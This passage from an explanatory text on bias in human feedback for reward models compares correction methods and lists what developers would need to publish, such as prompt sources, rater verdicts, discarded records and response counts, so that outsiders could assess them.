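| Random follow-up sample | Recording and filtering | People may decline, and raters may repeat shared errors |
| Weighting and doubly robust estimation | Prompt, rater, recording and filtering | The record must contain whatever drove selection |
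| Models of missing feedback | Recording | Results depend on assumptions about how people respond |
| Counterfactual pairs, regularisation and penalties | Any stage, through its effect on the reward model | The developer must know the proxy, and another may replace it |

The errors raters make when judging answers are the hardest to correct afterwards. Random sampling preserves them, and weighting can increase their influence. To find out whether raters missed false claims, for example, a developer needs people with more time or the means to check to judge at least some of the answers again.

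Outsiders could assess any of these remedies only if developers published more than a prompt, two answers and a label for each comparison. Developers would also need to say where each prompt came from, which model wrote each answer, how they assigned the pair, and which comparisons came from the same anonymous rater. They should publish the original verdicts, including ties and strengths of preference, and the records they discarded, with the reason for each. For volunteered feedback, they would need to report how many answers of each kind users saw and how many of those users rated.

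A company may be unable to release users' conversations for privacy reasons, but it could still publish these counts by topic and style of answer. If it corrects the reward model, it could release the scores from before and after the correction, with samples from policies trained on each set of scores. The spread of the scores matters too, because rescaling the rewards changes the effect of training without changing any ranking.

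With counts of shown and rated answers, outsiders could calculate the response rates but not the selection ratios, which depend on what people who did not respond thought of the answers. To estimate those ratios, outsiders would need labels for a random sample of the unrated answers and the number of people who declined to give a label.
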